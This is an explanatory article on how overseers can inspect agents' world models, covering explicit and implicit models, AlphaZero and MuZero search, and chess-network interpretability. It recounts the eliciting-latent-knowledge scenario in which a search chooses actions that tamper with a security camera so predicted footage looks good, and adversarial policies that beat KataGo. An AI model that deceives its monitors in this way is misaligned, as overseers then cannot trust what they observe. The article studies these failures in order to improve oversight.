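# Overseeing agents with explicit and implicit learned world models

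## World models, explicit and implicit, and what an overseer needs from them

A world model is a learned predictor of how an environment changes, especially in response to an agent's actions. An agent is any system that repeatedly observes its surroundings and acts on them, such as a chess program, a robot arm, or a language model that clicks through web pages. Some agents have a separate world model that engineers can run on its own. Others, above all language models, hold whatever predictive knowledge they have in their internal activations rather than in an identifiable part. The difference matters for oversight because, before an agent acts, an overseer would most like to check the consequences of the action.

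The idea of a world model is older than AI. In 1943 the psychologist Kenneth Craik suggested that an organism with a "small-scale model" of reality in its head could try out alternatives before acting. Early AI researchers wrote such models by hand, which worked for toy blocks on a tabletop but failed to scale. By the late 1980s the roboticist Rodney Brooks had given up on them, declaring that "the world is its own best model", as Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* recounts. Machine learning revived the idea. In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained neural networks to imitate a video game and then trained a player inside the imitation.

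### One robot, two routes

Suppose a warehouse robot has to carry a crate from the racks to the packing station. The main aisle takes 60 seconds. A cross-aisle past the loading door takes 40, but people sometimes step out of that door, and stopping for one adds 50 seconds. The robot's designers give it a reward, a numerical score, of 100 points for delivering the crate minus one point for every second the trip takes. The main aisle then earns 40 points. The cross-aisle earns 60 − 50p on average, where p is the chance of meeting someone, so the robot should take it only if it predicts that p is below 0.4.

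The policy is the function that chooses actions based on the current state. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) writes it as π(a | h, g), the probability of each action a given the agent's task g and the history h of its observations and actions. A policy can choose on its own. For example, after enough deliveries, a network may simply turn into the cross-aisle whenever the loading door is shut.

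A value function is a learned estimate of the total future reward from a state. At the mouth of the cross-aisle on a quiet morning, with p at 0.1, a good value function returns 55. The agent can rank its options by these values, but the values don't describe what each option involves. A value of 40 could mean an uneventful, certain trip down the main aisle or a dash past the loading door with a 40 percent chance of meeting a person.

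A world model supplies the missing description, usually in a compressed form. An encoder network compresses the camera images and the rest of the history into a latent state z, a vector of perhaps a few hundred numbers. The dynamics function maps a latent state and an action to the next latent state, or to a probability distribution over it, p(z′ | z, a). Some world models also have a decoder, which turns a latent state back into something a person can see, such as a picture of the aisle. The robot's software can feed each predicted state back into the dynamics function along with a further action. This produces an imagined trajectory, such as into the cross-aisle, past the door and up to the packing station, without moving the robot. (*A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) calls this a rollout and keeps "trajectory" for real experience.) The score of a route is the sum of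 the predicted rewards along its imagined trajectory, plus the value function's estimate for whatever lies beyond the last imagined step.

Zhu warns that the latent state need not correspond one to one with the state of the warehouse, since the encoder works only from the agent's own observations and keeps only the information that training led it to keep. In an extreme case, an encoder that maps every history to the same constant vector allows perfect prediction of the next latent state, even though the vector contains no information about the world.

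### Where explicit ends and implicit begins

An explicit world model is a separate component that someone can run to predict the effects of an action they choose. An implicit world model is predictive knowledge in the weights and activations of a network that has no separate component for it. Oh similarly distinguishes explicit models, which engineers can query directly, from implicit ones, which expose no standalone dynamics function.

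Designers decide where an explicit world model sits, but somebody has to show that an implicit one exists. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) proposes criteria for showing this. A simple function, typically a linear one, must map the network's activations onto a simplified description of the world, which in the paper's example is a robot vacuum cleaner's place on a floor plan. An equally simple function must not be able to recover that description from the raw input, because then the network would have learned nothing of its own. Nor must one be able to recover it from the output, because then the task would have forced the result. The criteria cover only the present state, and the paper leaves the effects of actions to later work. A network could therefore meet them by tracking where the robot is, without being able to predict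 what turning left would do. Tracking the robot is part of a world model in the sense used here, but an overseer most wants the ability to predict the effects of actions.

Researchers disagree about how much of the rest language models have. *General agents contain world models* (2025) argues that sufficiently general agents must have learned an implicit world model, while Quanta Magazine describes what researchers have found inside language models as "bags of heuristics", rules of thumb that do not form a coherent whole.

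Some systems are hard to classify as explicit or implicit. For example, a developer might prompt a language model to simulate a warehouse and describe the ten seconds after a robot turns into the cross-aisle. If the developer's program makes this request as a separate call and chooses the route by comparing the answers, the language model is serving as an explicit world model, since anyone can give it an action and get a prediction. Zhu lists several web agents with this design. The knowledge behind the predictions is still implicit in the network. If the same language model instead writes a forecast into its own reasoning while choosing a route, there is no separate component, and the forecast is one more output of the policy.

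A video predictor trained on security-camera footage does not meet the definition for a different reason. It takes no action as input, so it averages over whatever the robots in the footage did. It can forecast what usually happens next in the aisle, but an engineer cannot use it to predict what would happen if a robot turned left. A value function on its own does not meet the definition either, because it contains no transition model.

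Other systems change category between training and use. Zhu describes Fast-WAM, a robot-control model that learns to predict video and actions together but generates its actions in deployment without predicting any frames. An agent may also do something like planning without an explicit world model. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) characterises planning so that such agents can qualify, though their world models, if they have any, are implicit.

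### Planning, practice and outside evaluation

An overseer who knows that an agent has an explicit world model still needs to know how the agent uses it. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three modes of use, which give an overseer very different material to work with.

In decision-time planning, the agent uses its world model while choosing an action. The robot reaches the fork, simulates a trajectory down each aisle, compares 55 with 40 and turns into the cross-aisle. Because it makes these forecasts while choosing, engineers can store them.

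*Understanding Decision-Time vs. Background Planning in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Alver and Precup, 2022) treats background planning as the main alternative to decision-time planning. In background planning, the agent uses the model only in training, to improve a policy that later acts without it. The robot practises thousands of imagined deliveries overnight, and by morning the engineers could delete the world model without changing how the robot behaves. Yet the policy can retain the biases of its imagined experience, as Wang and colleagues point out. If nobody ever stepped out of the loading door in the imagined warehouse, the policy never learned to slow down there, and the morning's logs contain no forecast that would reveal the gap.

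The remaining use is external evaluation, in which a safety team runs the robot's policy inside a world model to see how it behaves on a day when the loading door is busy. According to Wang and colleagues, the value of this test depends on whether the model is independent enough of the system being evaluated and whether the simulated conditions cover the ones the robot will meet. If the team uses the robot's own world model, the simulation will have the same errors and gaps as that model.

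Ha and Schmidhuber's racing-car agent uses a predictive model to choose actions without producing a forecast that an overseer could inspect. Its controller receives the latent state of the current image and the internal state of a memory network trained to predict the next latent state, but it never simulates a future trajectory. The agent averaged 632 points over 100 tracks with the latent state alone and 906 with the memory network's state added. Some of that gain may come from memory of the past rather than prediction of the future, since the network provides both.

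### Four tests of a prediction

A prediction's usefulness to an overseer depends on four properties. It is readable if a person can understand it in the form in which it appears, and accurate if it matches what would happen. It is used if its content caused the action, so that a different prediction would have changed the action. Its coverage is the extent to which it includes the consequences the overseer cares about. A prediction can fall short on any one of these properties and still have the other three.

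An overseer needs to be able to read the world model's predictions. Suppose the robot's dynamics function correctly predicts that a worker is about to step out of the loading door, so the planner sends the robot down the main aisle, which is slower. The prediction is a vector of several hundred numbers with no decoder attached. The overseer sees the robot take the slow route for no apparent reason and can't distinguish this from a fault.

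**Accurate.** Suppose the robot now has a display that shows its forecast as a floor plan with people marked on it. The forecast shows the worker waiting by the door, so the robot takes the cross-aisle, but the worker walks out. Errors like this grow with the length of the forecast, because each predicted state becomes the input for the next prediction. If a model has a 99 percent chance of getting each one-second step right, and errors never correct themselves, the chance that a 60-second forecast is right throughout is 0.99⁶⁰, or about 55 percent.

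A worse kind of inaccuracy is in the model's predictions about routes the robot doesn't take. Say the model wrongly puts the chance of meeting someone in the cross-aisle at 70 percent every morning. The robot therefore always takes the main aisle and arrives after 60 seconds, exactly as predicted, so its perfect record doesn't reveal the error. *Does Your World Model Know Actions Have Consequences?* (Gaggar, Berry and Murphey, 2026) argues that current metrics have this flaw, because neither the clarity of a model's reconstructed images nor the agent's success at its task measures whether the model is right about alternative actions. The paper proposes perturbing the action and examining how the prediction changes.

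An overseer needs a world model that the agent **uses** to choose its actions. If engineers add a forecasting display to a robot whose policy has already been trained, the forecasts can be clear, correct and complete but have no effect on how the robot moves. If an engineer overwrites the forecast with one in which a crowd fills the cross-aisle, the robot still turns into it. Implicit models raise the same problem, but it is harder to see. Li and colleagues describe a network whose activations fall into two parts, one containing a world model and the other feeding the output. A probe, a small classifier trained to read a chosen fact from activations, would find the world model but reveal nothing about why the network acts as it does. The remedy is to change the activations and check whether the output changes. Researchers who found a neuron that tracked the sentiment of product reviews did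 this by fixing its value and checking that the text the network generated became positive or negative accordingly.

**Coverage.** On its way down the cross-aisle, the robot nudges an empty trolley aside, and the trolley comes to rest across a fire exit. The forecast showed the robot's path, the people nearby and the crate arriving after 40 seconds. It was legible and accurate in everything it showed, and the robot chose its route because of it. But the forecast did not include the trolley, and training did not teach the model to include it, because the reward contains no term for fire exits. Wang and colleagues describe the general problem in terms of sufficiency: two histories can be equivalent for predicting reward and still differ in a variable needed to choose between safe actions.

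There is some evidence that this happens outside thought experiments. *Beyond Plausible Prediction* (Hu, Cristea and colleagues, 2026) studied models that predict what will follow from an action on a web page. Human judges found 86.1 percent of 3,000 such predictions plausible, which is a weaker standard than accurate. A plausible prediction can still omit the fact the decision depends on. For example, a model may predict that a software update "will be installed successfully" but leave out that it comes from an unverified source. This example does not show how often such omissions occur. Hu and colleagues also trained models to preserve the decisive evidence. The predictions could become substantially better at including it while the decisions about whether to proceed, ask or refuse got worse, so better coverage did not ensure that the agent would use the evidence.

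*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) presents the hardest version of the coverage problem, in which an AI guards a diamond. A learned predictor outputs what the security camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, people judge the predicted footage, and a search procedure picks actions whose footage looks good. Some sequences swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the search selects them because the predictor correctly predicts that their footage will look excellent. The footage hides the tampering as a result of the search rather than an accident of training, since the search favours tampering wherever tampering looks best. Yet the predictor must in some sense register the tampering to predict the footage so well, so the fact the overseer needs is somewhere in the latent computation.

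### Two expectations

Those who expect separate world models to make consequences auditable are right that the alternative is hard to audit. In current language agents, as *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026) observes, the pieces of a world model are scattered across prompts, weights, data stores, tools and controller code, where they are hard to inspect and update. A separate model gives the overseer one place to look before the robot moves. The Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory (2026), in *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models*, calls this "a more structured path to transparency", and Wang and colleagues add that distinguishing prediction from planning and action lets an investigator work out which of them failed. Others expect separation only to move the opacity elsewhere. The Shanghai team itself concedes that the networks doing the predicting remain uninterpretable,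 and warns that realistic simulations can lead operators to trust them too much. In Ha and Schmidhuber's racing agent, the controller is a linear function with 867 parameters, while the vision and memory networks that supply its inputs have about 4.8 million. The controller is simple because those networks do the difficult processing. On this view, a warehouse overseer who wants to know why the robot turned left must now ask what information the latent state kept, why the dynamics function changed it as it did, and what the value function measured.

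## Search trees and evaluation networks in AlphaZero-style agents

If an agent's predicted states were always correct and anyone could read them, whatever an overseer still couldn't understand would lie in the value function and the policy. AlphaZero comes close to this case. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes the program, from the company DeepMind, which learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go by playing against itself, starting with only the rules. It played 100 chess games against Stockfish, a champion engine of the time, and won 28, drew 72 and lost none.

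AlphaZero plans at decision time using the true rules of the game, supplied by its programmers. Strictly speaking, it has no world model, because the part that predicts the next state was not trained. When the search tries a bishop on d3, ordinary code moves the bishop, and the resulting board is always correct and readable to anyone who plays chess. The rules determine the board after each reply, so AlphaZero has to predict only which reply the opponent will choose, and it in effect assumes an opponent that plays as it does. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) examines AlphaZero's successor, MuZero, which plans with learned dynamics, so its predicted states are not guaranteed to be correct or readable.

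### One move, 800 simulations

AlphaZero has a single neural network with two outputs, a policy and a value function. For a board s, the policy gives a probability for each legal move, and the value function gives a number v between −1 (a certain loss) and +1 (a certain win). Monte Carlo tree search uses both outputs to build a tree of possible continuations from the current board. For every move a from a board s, the tree stores the network's prior probability, P(s, a); the number of visits so far, N(s, a); and the average of all the values found below that move, Q(s, a).

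Each simulation normally adds one position to the tree, in four steps:

1. Selection. Starting from the current board, the program repeatedly follows the move with the highest score, until it reaches a board that is not yet in the tree. The score is

   Q(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √(Σ_b N(s, b)) / (1 + N(s, a))

2. Expansion. The program applies the rules to produce the new board and adds it to the tree.
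3. Evaluation. The network runs once on the new board and returns priors for its moves and a value v.
4. Backup. The program passes v back up the path, averaging it into Q at each step. It flips the sign at every turn, because what is good for White is bad for Black.

*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) gives the selection rule for Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that follows AlphaZero's design. The rule scores each move by adding two terms. The first favours moves that have turned out well so far, and the second is a bonus for moves with few visits, proportional to the move's prior and scaled by a number c.

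Take a board with only three legal moves, and let c be 1.25. After 100 simulations the tree might look like this, if unvisited moves start with a value of 0:

| Move | Prior | Visits | Average value | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rook move | 60% | 70 | 0.50 | 0.106 | 0.606 |
| Pawn push | 39.9% | 30 | 0.46 | 0.161 | 0.621 |
| Queen sacrifice | 0.1% | 0 | 0 | 0.013 | 0.013 |

The next simulation follows the pawn push because that move has had fewer visits, even though its average is lower. Suppose the simulation ends at a new board, or leaf, and the network scores that board at 0.7 for the player to move at the top of the tree. The pawn push now has 31 visits, and its average rises from 0.46 to 0.468.

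The search never tries the queen sacrifice. After 800 simulations, its bonus is 1.25 × 0.001 × √800, or about 0.035, while both other moves still score around 0.5. With c held constant, the search would need about 160,000 simulations before trying it. If the other two averages settle near 0.50 and 0.47, the search ends with roughly 590 visits for the rook move, 210 for the pawn push and none for the sacrifice. AlphaZero plays the most visited move, so it moves the rook. If the sacrifice forces checkmate in three, applying the rules to it would have confirmed this exactly, but the search never did so.

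The engine's settings determine whether a move can disappear like this. In the self-play games that produce Leela's training data, every unvisited move on the current board starts with the value of a guaranteed win, so the search tries each one at least once. In ordinary play, Leela gives unvisited moves a much lower starting value, so the search may never try some of them.

### What the tree records and what it leaves out

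An auditor can read every quantity in the table for every board in the tree, as well as the main line, which is the sequence of moves that the search rates best for both sides. These records have an advantage over most explanations of AI behaviour because the agent used them. The visit counts determine the move, so no experiment is needed to show that they mattered.

There are a great many of them, though. AlphaZero searched about 80,000 chess positions per second. In the match against Stockfish it had one minute per move, enough for some 4.8 million positions. (Stockfish went through 70 million per second.)

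The tree doesn't record why the leaf below the pawn push scored 0.7. The score is also ambiguous, since it could mean a 70 percent chance of winning with a draw otherwise, or an 85 percent chance of winning and a 15 percent chance of losing. Leela's network outputs separate probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss, which removes the ambiguity but still doesn't explain the evaluation. An auditor could partly explain a score from the 2016 version of Stockfish by listing how much each feature contributed, because its evaluation was a weighted sum of hand-written features such as material, pawn structure and king safety. AlphaZero has no such features to list, and Stockfish's developers introduced a neural evaluation in 2020.

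The tree also does not record why the queen sacrifice had a prior of 0.1 percent. Training adjusts the network to minimise (z − v)² − πᵀ log p, plus a small penalty on large weights. Here z is the final result of the game, p is the vector of priors, and π is the share of visits that each move received in the search. The value function learns how games from such positions tended to end, and the policy learns to imitate earlier searches. A low prior may well mean that earlier searches gave similar moves few visits. A researcher has to examine the network's internals to find out which moves it treats as similar.

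### Human concepts, and some new ones

The first large attempt was *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), by McGrath and colleagues. AlphaZero was trained without human games, so any human chess concept in its network was learned independently. The researchers trained linear probes to read such concepts from the activations at each layer and at successive points in training, which let them plot where and when the network represented each concept. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) recounts, for example, that the concept of the bishop pair (still having both bishops) is clearest in the middle to late layers and very late in training.

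McGrath and colleagues also predicted the network's value output from a set of human concepts. The result resembles Stockfish's old list of evaluation terms, but it is only an approximation that researchers fitted to the network's output. Probes alone can't show that the bishop pair contributed to a score of 0.7, and the study did not examine the search.

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) started from the search tree instead of a list of human concepts. They took a line of play that AlphaZero preferred and an inferior line from the same tree, and looked for a direction in the network's activations that separated the two. They minimised ‖v‖₁ subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t, where v is the direction (not the value function) and z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the activations along the preferred and inferior lines. Minimising ‖v‖₁ keeps most entries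 of v at zero. The resulting direction may represent something that the preferred line has more of.

The researchers kept only the candidate directions they could teach to an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than a fifth of the relevant positions. This test removed 97.6 percent of the candidates. They then tested the rest for novelty by checking whether AlphaZero's own games accounted for each direction better than human games did, which removed 27.1 percent of them. Out of every 1,000 candidates, 17 or 18 passed both tests.

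Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to solve positions that exemplified the surviving concepts. After studying AlphaZero's moves in similar positions, all four did better on new ones. In one position, most players would capture a pawn with Rxh5, but AlphaZero retreats its queen with Qc1. The published search lines run for several moves and end with an evaluation that White is better. A reader can follow every move without seeing that the point is to regroup White's pieces on the other side of the board.

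Schut, Tomasev and colleagues (2025) call the human study preliminary in the journal version, and it included only four grandmasters. The score also measured agreement with AlphaZero. That is somewhat useful to an overseer, because a person who has absorbed a concept can better anticipate what the program will do. But the grandmasters learned to choose AlphaZero's moves, and the experiment did not test whether they could tell when AlphaZero was wrong.

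### Look-ahead outside the tree

Leela's policy network plays strong chess with no search at all. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), by Jenner and colleagues, investigated whether the network itself calculates ahead. It is a transformer, the type of network behind language models, and it treats each of the 64 squares as a language model treats a word. The researchers used puzzles with one clearly best line of play and ran three tests:

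- They copied the activations for a single square from an altered board into a run on the original board. The correct move became much less likely when that square was the destination of the third move in the line, which is the player's own next move after the opponent's reply.
- They cut the one attention link that carries information from that square back to the destination of the first move. This did more damage than cutting all the other links in the same attention head.
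- They trained probes to predict the third move from the activations. In a replication by Sandmann and colleagues, the accuracy reached 90 percent on puzzles that the network solves.

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found traces of positions up to seven moves ahead and of several alternative lines, although the effect varied greatly between positions.

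These results mean that an auditor who reads the search tree sees only part of an AlphaZero-style agent's planning. The network also plans in its activations, and this planning partly determines the prior in the selection formula but leaves no record in the tree.

Leela can also find the correct move in an intermediate layer and then choose a different one. Sandmann and colleagues applied its policy output to the activations at each intermediate layer to see which move it would have chosen had it stopped there. In 8,648 puzzles, the correct move ranked first at some layer but not at the final one. All three look-ahead tests gave similar results on these puzzles and on solved ones, so the look-ahead itself was working. The late layers increasingly shifted the network's choice toward safe play. In a general set of puzzles, 57 percent of those where the network dropped the correct move involved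 a sacrifice, compared with 26 percent of those it solved. When the researchers altered the activations to put less weight on the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7 percent of the puzzles where it had dropped the correct move.

Search corrects most of the policy's mistakes. With a single evaluation, Leela plays the policy's top move and gets none of these puzzles right. The share with the correct first move rises to 53.7 percent with 8 evaluations, 92.0 percent with 128 and 97.8 percent with 800. It helps that the policy still gave the correct move a median probability of 16 percent, far more than the 0.1 percent in the example above. The value function also helps, because in 97.0 percent of these puzzles it scored the position after the correct move higher than the position after the policy's top move.

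Search helps much less when the value function is wrong too. Sandmann and colleagues also ran Leela's self-play search, which tries every first move at least once. It missed the solution in 49 of the 8,648 puzzles. In most of those, the value function scored the position after the winning move as lost, so the search made few further visits to that move.

Newer work tries to trace a whole decision through the network. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) replaced the layers of a Leela network with approximations made of thousands of simpler features, then changed individual features to see which ones affected a move. In one position, White can give checkmate at once by capturing on h7 with the queen, but the policy gave that move a probability of 28.8 percent and a pawn capture 35.8 percent. The researchers traced the checkmate's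 low probability to features that put too much weight on defensive duties around the pawn on g2. This is the kind of explanation an auditor wants for a winning move's low prior, but producing it for one position took a detailed case study.

Lin and colleagues also checked some of their features against the rules of chess, which few other domains would allow. A feature for the squares that a player's knight can reach was right every time it was active. A feature for checkmate threats by the opponent's queen was right 67 percent of the time, but it was active for only 10 percent of such threats, so an auditor who watched only that feature would miss the rest. Lin and colleagues attribute such low figures to several features sharing one concept. *Chessformer* (2026) reports features for forks and pins in another chess network, Maia-3, and ties each one to particular squares, which makes them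 easier for a chess player to check.

### A blind spot that search does not remove

The best evidence that a readable tree can lead to bad decisions comes from Go. KataGo is a superhuman Go program that searches in AlphaZero's style, using the true rules of the game. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) trained an opponent solely to beat it. This attacker won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo, but *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) notes that amateurs beat the attacker easily. The attacker wins mainly by getting KataGo to connect its stones in a large ring and then capturing the ring, which KataGo fails to protect in time. One of the researchers learned to do this without a computer and beat several superhuman programs.

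The attack could still beat KataGo when KataGo searched more, using up to ten million visits per move. Every board position in those search trees was correct, so the likely explanation is that the network misjudges ring-shaped groups. Averaging values across the tree can cancel errors that differ from leaf to leaf, but not an error that all the leaves share.

KataGo's developer responded by adding positions from such attacks to its training data. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), a newly trained ring attack won 65 percent of its games against the December 2023 version, which used 4,096 visits per move. The developer then added positions from that attack too, but another attack won 56 percent against the May 2024 version at 65,536 visits per move. These win rates are lower than the original one, so the extra training did make attacks harder. However, the later attacks built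 differently shaped rings, which suggests that the network had learned to handle the examples better than ring attacks in general.

A readable tree would have been useful to a human here. The researchers describe the shapes in these attacks as easy for people to handle correctly, so a competent amateur who looked at the right board in KataGo's tree might have seen that the ring was in trouble, whatever the value function returned. With a latent state and no decoder, there would have been no board to look at. Even with a readable tree, though, the amateur would have to find the right board among thousands or millions of others, and when an amateur and KataGo disagree about an ordinary position, the amateur is usually wrong.

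### Summarising a tree for people

The main line is the oldest summary of a search, and Silver and colleagues published AlphaZero's main lines for twelve popular openings. It shows the predicted moves, but not which alternatives the search discarded or why. Since 2017 a software project called DecodeChess has tried to derive fuller explanations from engines' trees, and a small research field called explainable search has developed since about 2020. *Towards Explaining Monte-Carlo Tree Search by Using Its Enhancements* (2025) looks for explanations in the improvements that programmers add to the basic algorithm. One common improvement marks positions as proven wins or losses, and "this move loses by force" is a much better explanation than an average value of −0.4.

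*Toward Template-Free Explainability for Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Lu, Bahavarnia and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to explain tree searches. Earlier systems needed rules in formal logic that people had to rewrite for each new problem. Here, a user asks a question in plain language, and the software assigns it to one of a fixed set of question types. It then checks whether the recorded tree contains enough evidence for an answer and, if not, extends the search in the relevant direction. The language model then writes an explanation from the visit counts, values and risk estimates.

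Suppose an auditor asks such a system why the agent in the example didn't sacrifice its queen. The recorded tree has no visits for that move, so the system would run more simulations on it. If these reveal the forced checkmate, the auditor has found a real mistake. If they return a value of −0.4 instead, the system might write that the agent rejected the sacrifice because it loses. That would be false, because the agent never evaluated the sacrifice. The move's prior was too low for the search to try it, and the −0.4 was computed only after the agent had chosen its move. An explanation therefore has to separate the evidence the agent used from evidence gathered later.

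Extending the search also doesn't correct errors in the value function, because the new simulations rely on the same network. In the Go games, a written summary of KataGo's tree would have repeated the network's misjudgement of the ring. An auditor would do better to examine the board itself and get a second opinion from a person or from a program with a different evaluation network.

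## MuZero's learned model: states trained to predict value, not appearance

AlphaZero's search tree is readable because the rules of the game produce a real board at every node. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, which replaces those rules with a learned dynamics function. MuZero matched AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi, and set a new record across 57 Atari games, where earlier planning programs had done poorly. But each node of its search tree contains a latent state instead of a board. In chess, that state is an array of 16,384 numbers, and nobody specified what any of them should mean.

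### Three functions and one loss

MuZero has three learned functions, where k counts imagined steps:

- The representation function h is the encoder. It turns the observations so far into a latent state, s⁰ = h(o₁, …, oₜ).
- The dynamics function g takes a latent state and an action, and returns a predicted reward and the next latent state: rᵏ, sᵏ = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ).
- The prediction function f returns a policy and a value for a latent state: pᵏ, vᵏ = f(sᵏ).

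The search works much as in AlphaZero, except that g produces each new node. Anyone can run g on an action of their choice, so the world model is explicit in the sense used here. *Cost-Driven Representation Learning for Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control* (2026), among others, describes the model's dynamics as implicitly learned, but this means that training sets no target for the next latent state.

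Each training example is a stretch of a game that the agent really played. The software encodes the first position, runs g through the next five actions that the agent took, and compares the predictions at each step with what happened. The loss is

l = Σₖ [ lʳ(uₜ₊ₖ, rᵏ) + lᵛ(zₜ₊ₖ, vᵏ) + lᵖ(πₜ₊ₖ, pᵏ) ] + c‖θ‖²

- The reward term lʳ compares the predicted reward with the real one, u.
- The value term lᵛ compares the predicted value with a target z. In board games z is the final result. In Atari it is the next ten rewards plus the search's own estimate of what follows them.
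- The policy term lᵖ compares the predicted policy with π, the search's visit shares, as in AlphaZero.
- The last term penalises large weights θ.

No term in MuZero's training loss compares sᵏ with the real position after k moves, or even with the latent state that h would produce from that position. Schrittwieser and colleagues write that the latent state has "no semantics of environment state attached to it".

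In board games, MuZero's training loss also omits the reward term, because nothing is scored before the end. The model is then trained to predict only who won and how often the search visited each move. The search considers only legal moves at the position where the agent has to play, so predicting its visits five moves ahead requires a fair idea of which moves will be legal by then. In chess, this depends on where nearly every piece stands. The policy term can therefore make the latent state encode much of the board, although the model is never trained to predict the board itself.

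### Value equivalence and a blocked fire exit

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, supplied a theory for this kind of training. A model consists of rewards r and transition probabilities p. Together with a policy π, it defines an update that turns any function v of the state into another:

T_π[v](s) = E[ r(s, A) + γ v(S′) ]

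Here A is the action the policy picks, S′ is the state that follows, and γ is a discount on later rewards. Two models are value equivalent, for a given set of policies and set of functions, if they produce the same update for every policy and function in those sets. As the sets grow, fewer models are value equivalent to the environment, until only a perfect description of it remains.

Requiring a model to give the right updates for only a small set of functions can leave much of the model undetermined. For example, the transition table of an environment with 100 states and 4 actions has 39,600 free numbers. By a bound in the paper, a model that gives the right update for every policy and for ten independent functions can still have up to 36,000 of those numbers free.

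Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, studied a looser requirement, under which a model only has to give the correct value of each policy. They showed that, under mild assumptions, MuZero's loss is an upper bound on a model's error by this standard. They also proved that planning with any model that meets the standard for all policies leads to an optimal policy. But many different models can meet it, because a model may give any dynamics to features of the world that never affect the value.

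The warehouse robot and its trolley show what this permits. Suppose nobody is around, so the robot earns 60 points for taking the cross-aisle and 40 for taking the main aisle. On some mornings the trolley is well away from the fire exit. On others it is where the robot will nudge it in front of the exit without losing any time.

| | Trolley clear of the exit | Trolley beside the exit |
|---|---|---|
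| Reward for the cross-aisle | 60 | 60 |
| Reward for the main aisle | 40 | 40 |
| Best route | Cross-aisle | Cross-aisle |
| Exit after the cross-aisle | Open | Blocked |

Every reward, value and policy target is the same on both kinds of morning, so an encoder can map both to one latent state and still reach the lowest possible loss. If it does, no decoder can recover the difference, because it receives the same latent state for both. If the two kinds of morning are equally common, a decoder trained to minimise squared error will show one faint trolley beside the exit and another clear of it.

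The theory allows the encoder to merge the two mornings but doesn't require it, so a large network may still keep the trolley's position. Even then, the loss doesn't train g to predict the trolley's movement correctly. An imagined trajectory could show the trolley standing still or passing through a wall without making the robot's plans any worse. An overseer who starts to care about fire exits after training can't rely on these latent states to contain information about them.

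### Two paths for the same journey

Researchers therefore had to look at what training puts into the latent states. In *Visualizing MuZero Models*, de Vries, Voskuil and colleagues (2021) used MountainCar, a toy problem in which a weak car must rock back and forth to get out of a valley. Two numbers, the car's position and velocity, describe the situation completely. They gave MuZero latent states of only four numbers and projected these into three dimensions for plotting.

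The encoder largely preserved the grid of positions and velocities, though neither was a training target. It also warped the grid, placing situations far apart if they looked almost alike but the car needed a long run-up to get from one to the other, and grouping situations with similar values together.

They then traced one successful run through the latent space in two ways. For one path, they encoded every real observation with h. For the other, they encoded only the first observation and let g generate the later states from the same actions. Both paths represent the same run, so they should coincide, but g's path went through a completely different region. This happened repeatedly. It can happen because the loss trains f to give the right outputs in both regions but has no term that pulls the regions together.

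Someone who learns to interpret latent states by matching them with real observations learns to interpret the states the encoder produces. They may need to learn separately how to interpret the imagined states, which are about the future.

The predictions were still useful for control despite the mismatch. De Vries and colleagues "blindfolded" their agents, letting them see the real state only at fixed intervals and rely on g in between. All of the agents still solved MountainCar when they saw the real state once every ten steps, though training had run the model only three steps ahead.

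### Decoded boards and blurred ghosts

Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, carried out the fullest attempt to turn MuZero's latent states into pictures. They trained agents on five games and added a decoder to each, with an extra loss for the difference between the decoded picture and the real observation. For the Atari games they also added a consistency loss, which pulls the latent states from g toward those from h. They trained a version of each agent without a decoder for comparison:

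| Game | Measure | With decoder | Without decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go on a 9×9 board | Elo rating | 1,089 | 1,000 |
| Gomoku (five in a row) | Elo rating | 1,049 | 1,000 |
| Breakout | Score | 359 | 383 |
| Ms. Pacman | Score | 4,529 | 3,733 |
| Pong | Score | 19.7 | 20.1 |

An 89-point Elo lead means winning about five games in eight. Some of the differences favor the decoder and others don't, and Guei and colleagues conclude that it did not significantly affect playing strength overall. Designers can apparently get pictures of the latent states without losing much performance, at least in these games.

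For positions like those late in training, images decoded from the encoder's latent states showed the stones in the right places in the board games. In the Atari games, the outlines generally matched, but the ghosts in Ms. Pacman were blurred and the ball in Breakout was missing. In all five games, the images were less accurate for positions from early in training, which the final agent no longer encountered. They showed stones that weren't there and left out bricks and ghosts.

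The latent state probably contains the ball in some form, even though the decoded picture doesn't show it. The policy and value depend on the screen only through the latent state, and an agent with no information about the ball, the most important object in Breakout, could hardly score 359 when the human testers in Schrittwieser and colleagues' comparison scored about 30. The decoder can leave the ball out with little effect on its loss, which adds up errors over the whole picture, because the ball covers very few pixels. An overseer who sees no ball in the picture therefore can't tell whether the agent has lost track of it or the decoder has failed to draw it.

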